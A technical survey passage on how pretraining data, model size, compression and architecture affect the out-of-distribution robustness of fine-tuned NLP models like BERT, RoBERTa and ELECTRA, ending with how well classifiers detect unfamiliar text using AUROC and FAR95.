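Krishna and colleagues tested how little pretraining text is enough, using ELECTRA-small, a transformer with 14 million parameters. During its pretraining, a helper network fills in masked words and the main network learns to spot the wrong ones. For each of ten datasets, they pretrained the model on only the text of the training examples, then fine-tuned it on the same examples with their labels. They also tried pretraining on an equal amount of random Wikipedia text, and they tested the standard version, which was pretrained on 10 to 500 times as much text from Wikipedia and books.

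| Dataset | Size (MB) | No pretraining | Own text | Same amount of Wikipedia | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 27 | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Quora questions | 43 | 82.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65 | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 461 | 61.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,427 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |

The researchers divide the gain from pretraining on the task's own text by the gain from standard pretraining. For MultiNLI this gives (78.4 − 65.5) / (82.3 − 65.5) ≈ 77%. The average over the ten datasets is 104%, so pretraining on the small task datasets did slightly better on average than pretraining on the large standard corpus. Pretraining on one dataset and fine-tuning on an unrelated one usually helped too, giving more than half of the standard gain in 88% of the combinations.

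Reading comprehension benefited more from outside text. On SQuAD, the model had an F1 of 15.8 without pretraining, 63.0 when pretrained on SQuAD's own text, and 76.0 with standard pretraining.

All of these test sets match the fine-tuning data, so the results concern accuracy rather than robustness. Some results hint, though, that the two kinds of model would behave differently on other text. On the Quora questions, the two kinds of pretraining led to nearly the same accuracy, but exactly one of the two models was right on 8.9% of the pairs. With two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model, this happened on about 5% of the pairs. The choice of pretraining text therefore affected which pairs a model got right.

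### Changing only the amount

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured robustness in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They took RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned each on samples of various sizes from a task's training data. They then plotted a curve of out-of-distribution scores against in-distribution scores for each model. Comparing the curves at the same in-distribution score separates extra robustness from higher accuracy.

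At equal ID scores, more pretraining text raised the average OOD score in inference and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering. The question answering result agrees with the SQuAD leaderboard, where most of the pretrained systems' advantage on new sources came with higher ID scores. There were exceptions to the average, such as BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions on which models fine-tuned on SQuAD did better with more pretraining. The largest amount of pretraining text was only about a third of BERT's, so the experiment doesn't show what RoBERTa gained from its additional text.

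In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggest why more text might help. They distinguish between being able to represent a grammatical feature and relying on it when an easier cue is available. In one of their 20 tasks, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the". Negative sentences have neither, so a model can classify the training data perfectly using either feature. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, which reveals which one the model learned to use.

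One study compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words with the public RoBERTa Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Models pretrained on 100 million words could already learn each grammatical feature when it was the only cue. But when a surface cue worked equally well, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used that instead. Only RoBERTa Base often followed the grammatical rule, though not consistently.

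A few counterexamples in the training data changed this, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |

This matches the finding of Tu and colleagues that pretrained models do well on HANS because they learn from rare counterexamples. One benefit of pretraining on a very large amount of text may be that it helps models learn from those few examples. The evidence is clearest up to 1 billion words, because RoBERTa Base was pretrained on text that was more varied as well as longer. Another limitation is that the sentences in all these tasks came from templates.

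### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on variety and coverage. They pretrained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, and then repeated the pretraining with one group of sources removed. They fine-tuned each version on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, and tested it on 27 question answering datasets from several domains. The table shows some of the changes relative to the model pretrained on the full Pile.

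| Removed | Share of text | Wikipedia questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| Academic papers | 13% | −0.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −0.3 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.5 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 27% | −3.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |

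The effect of coverage is visible in the PubMed row, where the model did much worse on biomedical questions after biomedical papers were removed from its pretraining data. But removing ordinary web pages reduced performance on those questions nearly as much, and it reduced performance on academic questions far more than removing academic papers did. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the web and books cover most subjects well enough to make up for a missing specialist source.

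The amount of text removed from the pretraining data predicts little on its own about how the score will change. Leaving out code and mathematics, a fifth of the text, lowered the model's score by almost nothing, while leaving out books, only 7% of the text, lowered it by 2.7 points. In another experiment, removing the 9% of a web collection that an automatic filter rated lowest in quality raised the average score by 2.5 points.

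Small differences between individual table cells are not reliable. Removing social media text, about 1% of the total, changed the academic score by 3.5 points, which is probably noise. Common Crawl is both the largest source and a very mixed one, so we can't tell from its row whether an effect comes from the amount of data or its variety.

Studies of image models have reached different conclusions. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that the amount of pretraining data was the main influence on robustness. Robustness did not change when they used a quarter as many types of object with four times as many pictures of each. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that larger and more diverse pretraining datasets both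 helped, but that the advantage over other models with the same ID accuracy vanished by the end of fine-tuning. The text results may be just as specific to their tasks and models.

### Unfamiliar inputs and biased labels

Better pretraining text can only help with errors that pretraining is able to prevent. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* separates two causes of failure. The inputs may be unlike anything in the labelled data, so that the model has to extrapolate, or they may look familiar but the labelled data contained a bias that no longer holds. The paper argues that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

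The argument starts from logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per feature. If the training inputs leave some directions of the feature space unused, and the training loss has a minimum, then gradient descent ends at

**ŵ** = **w**\* + **P**⊥**w**₀

Here **w**\* depends only on the labelled data, **w**₀ is the starting weights, and **P**⊥ keeps only the part of **w**₀ that is perpendicular to every training input. Pretraining changes **w**₀, so it can affect predictions only in directions that the labelled data doesn't cover.

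A toy sentiment classifier shows both cases. Suppose each review contains one informative word with weight *w*, and the probability of a positive label is 1 / (1 + e^−w).

- "Delicious" never occurs in the film reviews used for training, so its weight never changes. If it starts at 0, a restaurant review with this word gets a probability of 50%, which is no better than a guess. If pretraining has set the weight to 1.5, because "delicious" resembles other words of praise, the probability is 82%.
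- "Horror" occurs in ten training reviews, eight of them negative. The loss is lowest when the probability of a positive label is 20%, so training moves the weight to ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 from any starting point. On a website for horror fans, where most such reviews are positive, the pretrained classifier makes the same mistakes as the other one.

The division is less clean in a neural network, which shares its weights between words. The researchers therefore ran experiments, all on images. In one, they tinted half of the training pictures in a colour that depended on the object shown, then tinted the test pictures at random. Pretrained models scored close to the trend line for from-scratch models. When the researchers changed only the test pictures, by tinting them or turning them upside down, the pretrained models scored well above the line.

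The researchers also split about 51,000 sketches by how much each resembled a photograph. The pretrained models' advantage was much larger on the sketches that looked least like the training photos, though only 162 sketches were in the photo-like group.

Better-chosen fine-tuning data can remove a bias that pretraining leaves in place. In a collection of celebrity photos, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender to guess hair colour. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the entire collection gave little extra robustness, but fine-tuning it on 64 pictures of women, half of them copies with the hair colour edited, gave a lot.

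### Does this account hold for text?

The pretrained models in Tu and colleagues' experiments needed the counterexamples in MultiNLI to do well on HANS, so pretraining alone had not supplied the right rule. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* interprets the models' success on HANS as a limited form of extrapolation, from a few counterexamples to many similar cases.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe how bias in labelled text can mislead a classifier that looks for mentions of drug abuse in notes from two hospitals. If one hospital's training notes come mainly from patients selected for drug problems, the classifier can treat that hospital's typical abbreviations as a sign of drug abuse. It then raises too many false alarms once the hospital sends notes about all its patients. The researchers found that standard training is vulnerable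 to such changes, and that simply removing the link between hospital and label from the training data remains a strong remedy.

Other results suggest that the rule is too strict for text. On the film reviews that Kaushik's group had people rewrite, BERT lost far less accuracy than the SVM, even though both had learned from the same reviews with the same bias against horror films. The training reviews also contained better cues than genre, and BERT could use them. The toy classifier can't do this, because "horror" is the only cue in its review.

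In the grammar experiments of Warstadt and colleagues, by contrast, the surface cue had no exceptions in training, so the labelled data fit both the surface rule and the grammatical one. The two rules gave different answers only on test sentences unlike any in training, so pretraining could influence which rule the model followed. By this reasoning, pretraining should help most when the labelled data fits both the right rule and a wrong one, and least when the data favours the wrong one.

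Pretraining can also add biases. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* cites an image model that stayed sensitive to tennis balls, which were irrelevant to its new task, because they had been a category in its pretraining data.

### When the "unfamiliar" text is familiar

Contamination complicates all of these comparisons. In the simplest case, the pretraining text contains the test examples themselves, and a model may have memorized them. It can also contain their labels, as when a web page prints a review next to its star rating. More often, the pretraining text includes other documents from the same source. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews gets no labelled restaurant reviews during fine-tuning, but its pretraining text may have included thousands of unlabelled ones. It then has to transfer only the task to restaurant reviews, because it has already learned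 their vocabulary and style.

BERT helps test whether the gain comes from having seen similar text, because it was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, which contain few customer reviews and hardly any forum posts. Its performance still dropped less than the older models' did between film review datasets, and it scored far higher than BiDAF on SQuAD-style questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Its gain therefore did not depend on having processed much text from those sources. If anything, familiarity with the text helped BERT more on the in-distribution SQuAD test, since SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and that would make its generalization gap look larger.

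For models pretrained on the web, there is some evidence that pretraining on text from the test period helps, but much less than fine-tuning on labelled data from that period. Longpre and colleagues pretrained their model on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned and tested it on news, tweets and scientific papers from various years. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test text, even when the labelled data came from the same period as the test text. This drop was steeper when the test text was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older. Scores fell by 2.8 points for each year between the labelled data and the test text.

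A more direct approach is to count how often a text's word sequences appear in the pretraining data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) searched 1.3 trillion tokens of pretraining text for exact matches, to test whether rare sequences are associated with false answers from a language model. The counts were weak predictors on their own, but they improved predictions somewhat when combined with the model's confidence. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so the pretraining data can contain a passage's content even when the search finds no match.

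Another option is to control the pretraining text completely. Because OOD data is hard to define for large language models, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) begins with a small model trained only on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and tests it on stories with typos added. The test is almost certainly new to the model, but the shift is artificial. With natural text, there is usually a trade-off between making the test realistic and guaranteeing that the source is unfamiliar.

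Overlap between the pretraining data and the test data matters more for some uses than others. A developer who wants to label restaurant reviews loses nothing if the encoder was pretrained on many of them. But good results on those reviews are weak evidence that the encoder will do well on hospital notes or internal company messages, which are unlikely to be in any public pretraining text.

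## Do model size, compression or architecture matter?

Larger models usually score higher on both familiar text and new sources, but the gap between the two scores shrinks only slightly with size. Compressed models can lose skills that an ordinary test doesn't measure. It is still unclear whether transformers transfer better than other pretrained networks, because the published tests of pretrained ConvNets and of transformers without pretraining include almost no natural shifts.

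### BERT Base and BERT Large

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a variant that reuses the same weights in every layer, did not have smaller generalization gaps. In image recognition, by contrast, larger models tend to lose less performance on shifted data. The table compares BERT Base (about 110 million parameters) with BERT Large (about 335 million). Each figure is an average over all the shifts in a task, calculated from the published results.

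| Test | OOD score, Base | OOD score, Large | Loss, Base | Loss, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 90.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 79.6 | 78.2 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 49.3 | 62.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Inference across genres | 81.6 | 84.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

BERT Large has a higher OOD score than BERT Base on four of the five tests, including a 13-point lead in reading comprehension, but it doesn't lose less than BERT Base on any of them. On three tests, BERT Base loses so little that a larger model could hardly reduce the loss. BERT Large's extra loss in sentence similarity comes almost entirely from news text. With one score per model, this is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

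### GLUE-X

A later benchmark, *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers far more models. It fine-tunes 19 pretrained models on the training sets of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and tests them on 15 datasets from other sources. The models received no labelled or unlabelled text from those sources. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2 had to label reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian online shop Flipkart. The eight tasks also include inference, paraphrase, similarity and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

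The researchers tested people under similar conditions. Annotators received instructions and a few examples from the familiar dataset, then labelled 1,000 examples from each new dataset. At least two people labelled each example.

The main measure is the relative loss, which expresses the gap as a share of the ID score:

relative loss = (ID score − OOD score) / ID score

On average, the models scored 20% lower on new data than on familiar data. The best of them, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a relative loss of 16.3%. Human scores fell by about 8%, from 87.1 to 80.1, so ELECTRA-large went from 2 points ahead of people to 5.5 points behind.

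Nearly half of that 5.5-point deficit comes from CoLA, where people scored 59.0 and ELECTRA-large scored 37.9. Without CoLA, the averages are 83.2 for people and 79.9 for ELECTRA-large. ELECTRA-large beat people at sentiment, 94.7 to 92.4. The human scores are also less settled than the models' scores. In the preprint, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported a human average of 81.3. The human score on Quora, a paraphrase task, fell from 85.4 in the preprint to 78.5 in the later version.

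Some of the shifts are not natural, either. HANS, one of the two test sets for textual entailment, has sentences generated from templates. SICK, one of the three test sets for inference, uses a different convention for contradictions.

### Size within a family

In this table, arrows run from the smallest to the largest model of each family. The points lost are calculated from the published averages.

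| Family | Parameters (millions) | OOD score | Points lost | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 → 335 | 64.1 → 65.8 | 18.0 → 17.5 | 21.9 → 21.0 |
| RoBERTa | 125 → 355 | 68.7 → 71.6 | 16.5 → 16.2 | 19.4 → 18.5 |
| XLNet | 117 → 360 | 64.6 → 69.7 | 17.7 → 17.1 | 21.5 → 19.7 |
| BART | 139 → 406 | 65.9 → 70.4 | 17.2 → 16.7 | 20.7 → 19.2 |
| GPT-2 | 124 → 355 → 774 | 61.2 → 65.0 → 66.5 | 18.1 → 16.8 → 17.1 | 22.9 → 20.5 → 20.5 |
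| T5 | 61 → 223 → 738 | 65.4 → 70.1 → 72.8 | 14.9 → 15.9 → 14.9 | 18.6 → 18.5 → 17.0 |
| ELECTRA | 13 → 109 → 334 | 65.1 → 67.8 → 74.6 | 16.4 → 18.1 → 14.6 | 20.2 → 21.1 → 16.3 |

The OOD score rises with every increase in model size. The relative loss also falls each time, except from ELECTRA-small to ELECTRA-base, where the ID score rises by 4.4 points and the OOD score by only 2.7. For GPT-2, the last increase in size lowers the relative loss by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

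Across families, size predicts much less. T5-small has 61 million parameters and a relative loss of 18.6%, while BERT-large has 335 million and loses 21.0%. T5-small loses less mainly because its ID score is 2.9 points lower. Its average OOD score is also 0.4 points lower, and BERT-large beats it on six of the eight tasks.

T5 also scored unusually high on one task. After training on MRPC, a set of paraphrases from news text, it scored 71.6 on new paraphrase data, compared with 62.1 for BERT-large. T5 probably had an advantage here because its developers had already trained the original models on labelled GLUE tasks, including the Quora questions that serve as one of the new test sets for MRPC.

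### How both claims about size can be true

The claims that size does not matter and that it helps partly describe the same results in different units. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the performance loss in points, while Yang and colleagues measured it as a percentage of the ID score. From T5-small to T5-base, the loss grows from 14.9 to 15.9 points but falls from 18.6% to 18.5% of the ID score, because that score rises from 80.4 to 85.9.

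The measured effect of size also depends on which models are compared. BERT Base and BERT Large are one of the pairs least likely to show an effect. Even in GLUE-X, the larger model loses only half a point less than the smaller one, whereas ELECTRA-large loses 3.6 points less than ELECTRA-base. Neither benchmark reports how much these losses vary between training runs, so differences of half a point could be noise.

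The tasks also differ. A larger model can't reduce a loss that is already close to zero, as on restaurant reviews, but GLUE-X includes shifts on which every model does badly. Within GLUE-X, models with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores on MRPC, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Calderon and colleagues tested the effect of size more fairly because they used every source for both training and testing, so differences in difficulty between sources cancel out in the average drop in score. They compared several sizes of RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5 and BART on natural shifts. Larger models scored higher on both familiar and new sources, and their scores dropped less from familiar to new sources, particularly in classification.

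Most of this improvement follows a linear trend between ID and OOD scores. A straight line fitted to the 19 pairs of average ID and OOD scores in GLUE-X has a slope of 1.2 and accounts for 93% of the variation in OOD scores. Both RoBERTa models lie within 0.2 points of the line, and both BERT models lie less than a point below it. Making these models larger therefore added little robustness beyond what their ID scores predict. Awadalla and colleagues similarly found that neither size nor architecture changed the trend for fine-tuned question answering models.

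Larger models don't necessarily rely more on the words that people would use to justify a label. Yang and colleagues removed short phrases from reviews to find those that most affected each prediction, then compared them with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The overlap, measured by F1, was 20.5 for ELECTRA-small, 20.2 for ELECTRA-large and 11.5 for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large had the lowest overlap of all 19 models, although it labelled 93% of the new reviews correctly.

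### What compression removes

Developers often compress a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. In distillation, they train a small network to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, distilled from BERT Base, has 66 million parameters and six layers instead of twelve. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, and warned that testing only on familiar data may miss this loss.

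The paper's own evidence that DistilBERT is less robust than BERT Base is mixed. DistilBERT lost more in the shift from CNN to the Daily Mail, but both models lost an average of 1.5 points across the two directions. On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT scored 91.6% on new cuisines, slightly above BERT Base. DistilBERT was clearly less robust only on the inference test, where it lost an average of 1.7 points and BERT Base lost none.

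DistilBERT also does badly in GLUE-X, with an OOD score of 61.9 compared with 64.1 for BERT-base. But its ID score is lower too, and both models are about 0.8 points below the trend line. On these tests, distillation made the model less accurate on both ID and OOD data, without an extra drop on new sources.

ALBERT-base stores only 12 million parameters but scored 65.3 on the new data, more than BERT-base. It applies the same weights twelve times in a row, so it is as deep as BERT-base. Depth may therefore matter more than the number of separate weights, although the two models' pretraining also differed.

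The harm from compression is clearer on tests that target shortcuts. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT Base in several ways and fine-tuned each version three times. Besides HANS and PAWS, they used FEVER, in which a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence. FEVER's "symmetric" test sets are built so that the claim's wording alone doesn't help predict the answer. All of these test sets are artificial shifts.

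The last column shows each compressed model's relative loss divided by that of BERT Base, averaged over the three tasks. A value above 1 means compression hurt performance more on the constructed tests than on familiar data.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | FEVER (ID) | Symmetric FEVER | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 1 |
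| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 1.16 |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 66 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 1.16 |
| First six layers of BERT | 66 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 1.16 |
| Six layers, pretrained normally | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 1.13 |
| BERT, 20% of weights removed | 87 | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 1.09 |
| BERT, 60% of weights removed | 44 | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 1.13 |

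The last two models were made by pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero during fine-tuning. Removing a fifth of the weights slightly raised accuracy on MultiNLI but lowered accuracy on HANS by 4.3 points. A developer who tested only on MultiNLI would conclude that those weights were unnecessary. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, left accuracy on MultiNLI at 84% but lowered accuracy on HANS to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

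Du and colleagues argue that distillation itself contributes to the problem, because the distilled models have slightly higher ratios than the six-layer model with normal pretraining. But the difference is only 0.03, and all four six-layer models score close to the 50% that guessing would achieve on HANS. Most of the harm seems to come from halving the number of layers.

To find out where pruned models fail, Du and colleagues divided MultiNLI's ordinary test pairs into easy ones, which a model can solve with a shortcut, and hard ones. With 40% of its weights removed, the model was 16.1 points less accurate on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. With 85% removed, the gap was 22.7 points, so pruning preserves the shortcuts better than the rarer patterns. Tu and colleagues found that models need more passes through the data to learn such patterns, so training for longer than the five passes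 Du and colleagues used might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Architecture or pretraining?

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture influences robustness more than size does. Relative losses among the seven large models range from 16.3% to 21.0%, a wider gap than the one between model sizes within every family except ELECTRA.

BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large use essentially the same encoder, yet they lose 21.0%, 18.5% and 16.3%, which covers the entire range. They differ mainly in their pretraining. RoBERTa's pretraining used ten times as much text as BERT's, and ELECTRA learns to spot replaced words instead of filling in blanks. The results show that the choice of model family matters, but they are weak evidence about the effect of network design.

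Separating the two would require LSTMs, ConvNets and transformers, each with and without pretraining, on the same shifted tests. The existing evidence fills that grid unevenly:

| Architecture | Encoder trained only on the task | Pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Natural shifts in sentiment, similarity, inference and reading comprehension | Natural shifts, but mostly through ELMo, with a new network on top |
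| ConvNet | Natural shifts in sentiment and similarity | Familiar data and one artificial shift |
| Transformer | Familiar data and constructed tests such as HANS and PAWS | Natural shifts in every task |

The usual comparison of an LSTM (top left of this grid) with BERT (bottom right) changes both architecture and pretraining.

### ConvNets with pretraining

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, filled in part of the grid for familiar data. They built a transformer and three ConvNets, each with about 230 million parameters. The ConvNets use filters over neighbouring words instead of self-attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to all the others. The "lightweight" version uses windows of seven words, the "dilated" one uses windows of up to 31, and the "dynamic" one adjusts its filters to the word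 at each position. They pretrained all four models on the same web text by having them fill in missing stretches. Each arrow runs from accuracy without pretraining to accuracy with it.

| Model | IMDb | SST-2 | Question types | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.8 → 94.2 | 78.4 → 92.1 | 78.0 → 93.6 | 84.3 → 93.5 |
| Lightweight ConvNet | 85.9 → 93.6 | 81.7 → 92.2 | 82.2 → 93.6 | 87.2 → 93.6 |
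| Dilated ConvNet | 85.8 → 93.9 | 79.0 → 92.1 | 79.6 → 94.2 | 81.2 → 93.3 |
| Dynamic ConvNet | 85.7 → 93.4 | 82.8 → 91.6 | 80.2 → 92.4 | 85.1 → 93.9 |

Pretraining adds 6 to 16 points in every case, and the four pretrained models are within 2 points of one another. On single texts from a familiar source, the benefit of pretraining doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

On tasks that involve pairs of texts, however, the pretrained ConvNets did worse than the transformer. They reached only about 75% on MultiNLI, compared with 84% for the transformer, and an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD, compared with 90. Their filters can't directly connect a word in the premise with a distant one in the hypothesis. When Tay and colleagues added a single layer of attention between the two sentences, accuracy on MultiNLI rose to about 83%, so most of the transformer's advantage on this task came from a component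 that other networks can adopt.

The only shifted test that Tay and colleagues ran was COGS, in which a model learns to translate English sentences into logical formulas and is then tested on new combinations of familiar words and structures. The transformer and the ConvNets both scored 95% on familiar combinations and dropped by almost the same amount on new ones, to 77.5% and 76.9% respectively. However, the sentences are artificial, and the task is very different from labelling reviews. The film review test of Hendrycks and colleagues would be a natural next step, since Tay and colleagues already used both of its datasets.

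### Transformers without pretraining

Several researchers have trained transformers on labelled data alone, and these models do poorly even on text similar to the training data. In *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021), BERT averaged 53.2 on GLUE when trained from random weights and 80.9 when trained from pretrained ones. On STS-B, the sentence similarity task, it scored 8.3 from random weights and 86.7 from pretrained ones.

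Results also depend heavily on the training procedure. On MultiNLI, that network reached 61.4% from random weights, while Tu and colleagues got 67.9% with the same architecture. Without pretraining, a larger transformer can also be harder to train and end up less accurate. Krishna and colleagues got only 31.8% from RoBERTa Base, no better than guessing among three labels, but 65.5% from ELECTRA-small, which is about an eighth of the size.

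Tu and colleagues' scores on HANS and PAWS are still the main results on shifted data for such a network. They don't measure how much accuracy the network would lose under a natural shift, and its low in-distribution scores would make a small loss hard to interpret.

A transformer pretrained only on the task's own text would be more informative. Krishna and colleagues' ELECTRA-small, pretrained this way, reached 78.4% on MultiNLI, nearly the same as the 78.1% that Tu and colleagues reported for ESIM, an LSTM model. If both were tested on SNLI, neither in-distribution accuracy nor a huge collection of outside text could explain a difference between them. But Krishna and colleagues tested their models only on in-distribution data.

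### Encoders, decoders and newer models

BERT is an encoder, so it uses the words on both sides of each position. GPT-2 is a decoder, which processes text from left to right and learns to predict the next word. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between models pretrained to generate text and those pretrained to classify it or fill in blanks. For example, GPT-2 medium and BERT-large are similar in size and have relative losses of 20.5% and 21.0%. But their pretraining data differ, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

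*Seq vs Seq* (2025) removes that problem by training pairs of encoders and decoders with the same recipe, modelled on that of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. The encoders were better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders were better at generating text. Training each model further on the other's objective did not easily remove the difference. These comparisons measure accuracy but do not show which design loses less of it when the source of the text changes.

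Larger recent encoders follow the earlier pattern. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, the largest Qwen encoder scored 2 points higher on film reviews than the smallest, but its drop in score from Yelp to film reviews was no smaller.

Broader training data does not remove such losses either. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), classifiers that separate human-written from machine-written text did better on a held-out benchmark after training on several others, but they still scored far lower there than on familiar data.

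## Can the models tell when a text is unlike their training data?

A model that loses accuracy on a new source does less damage if it passes doubtful texts to a person. Fine-tuned transformers separate unfamiliar text from familiar text much better than older models do, even when their own confidence is the only signal. Scores based on distance or word probabilities often work better. But a model can be right about an unfamiliar text, and some shifts that greatly reduce accuracy are hard to detect.

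### When to abstain

A sentiment classifier with only two labels has to call a post about motorcycle parts positive or negative, when it would do better to abstain. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this "reject option" to Chow (1970), who derived the best trade-off between errors and abstentions. In the simplest case, a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of *c*. If the preferred label has probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the classifier should abstain whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*. If each abstention leads to a manual check, and one wrong label is as bad as ten checks, *c* is 0.1 and the cut-off is 90%.

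This rule needs trustworthy probabilities, and Desai and Durrett found that calibration often worsens on a new source. OOD detection only needs a score that tends to be higher for unfamiliar texts than for familiar ones.

### One score and two measures

The simplest score is the negative of the highest predicted class probability:

score(*x*) = −max_y p(*y*|*x*)

If the classifier calls a review positive with 97% confidence, the review gets a score of −0.97. A text with 55% confidence gets −0.55, which is higher and therefore more suspicious. The developer chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

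Two common measures show how well such a score works. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so a random score would get 50%. The false alarm rate at 95% recall, or FAR95, is the share of familiar texts that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Lower is better, and a random score would get 95% because it would flag both groups equally often.

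Here are two made-up classifiers, each with five familiar and five unfamiliar texts:

| Classifier | Confidence on familiar texts | Confidence on unfamiliar texts | AUROC | FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 | 80% | 40% |
| B | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52 | 88% | 60% |

Pairing each familiar text with each unfamiliar one gives 25 pairs. Classifier A has lower confidence on the unfamiliar text in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 80%. With only five unfamiliar texts, catching 95% means catching all five, so A has to flag every text with a confidence of 0.92 or less, including two of its five familiar texts.

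B ranks 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, but it gives one unfamiliar text a confidence of 0.96. Any threshold that flags that text also flags three familiar ones. A few confident mistakes can change FAR95 a lot while barely changing AUROC.

### Film review classifiers on other text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and recorded their confidence on five collections that were not in the training data: newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and space, image captions, news sentences, and the inference datasets RTE and SNLI. For RTE and SNLI, they joined each premise and hypothesis into one text. Each cell gives FAR95, then AUROC.

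| Unfamiliar text | Bag of words | LSTM, word2vec | ConvNet, GloVe | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 100 / 17 | 94 / 44 | 71 / 64 | 35 / 83 | 22 / 90 |
| Captions | 61 / 77 | 92 / 55 | 63 / 73 | 22 / 93 | 61 / 89 |
| News | 100 / 58 | 90 / 58 | 63 / 74 | 48 / 85 | 65 / 83 |
| RTE | 100 / 63 | 93 / 36 | 56 / 77 | 32 / 89 | 36 / 90 |
| SNLI | 81 / 56 | 92 / 53 | 63 / 74 | 28 / 92 | 29 / 92 |
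| Mean | 88.4 / 54.2 | 92.2 / 49.3 | 63.1 / 72.5 | 33.0 / 88.1 | 43.0 / 88.7 |

The word2vec LSTM is no better than chance at detecting texts unlike its training data, and the bag-of-words model is barely better. BERT Base does far better than both, but it would still flag a third of ordinary film reviews to catch 95% of the other texts.

RoBERTa has the highest mean AUROC but a worse mean FAR95 than BERT Base, for the same reason as classifier B. The captions and the news raise its mean FAR95. Most captions get lower confidence than most reviews, which gives an AUROC of 89%, but some get confidence as high as a typical review. A threshold that catches those captions also flags 61% of the reviews. BERT Base is the better choice for a developer who has to catch nearly every text unlike the training data, but the two models rank texts about equally well for a person who can only check a few.

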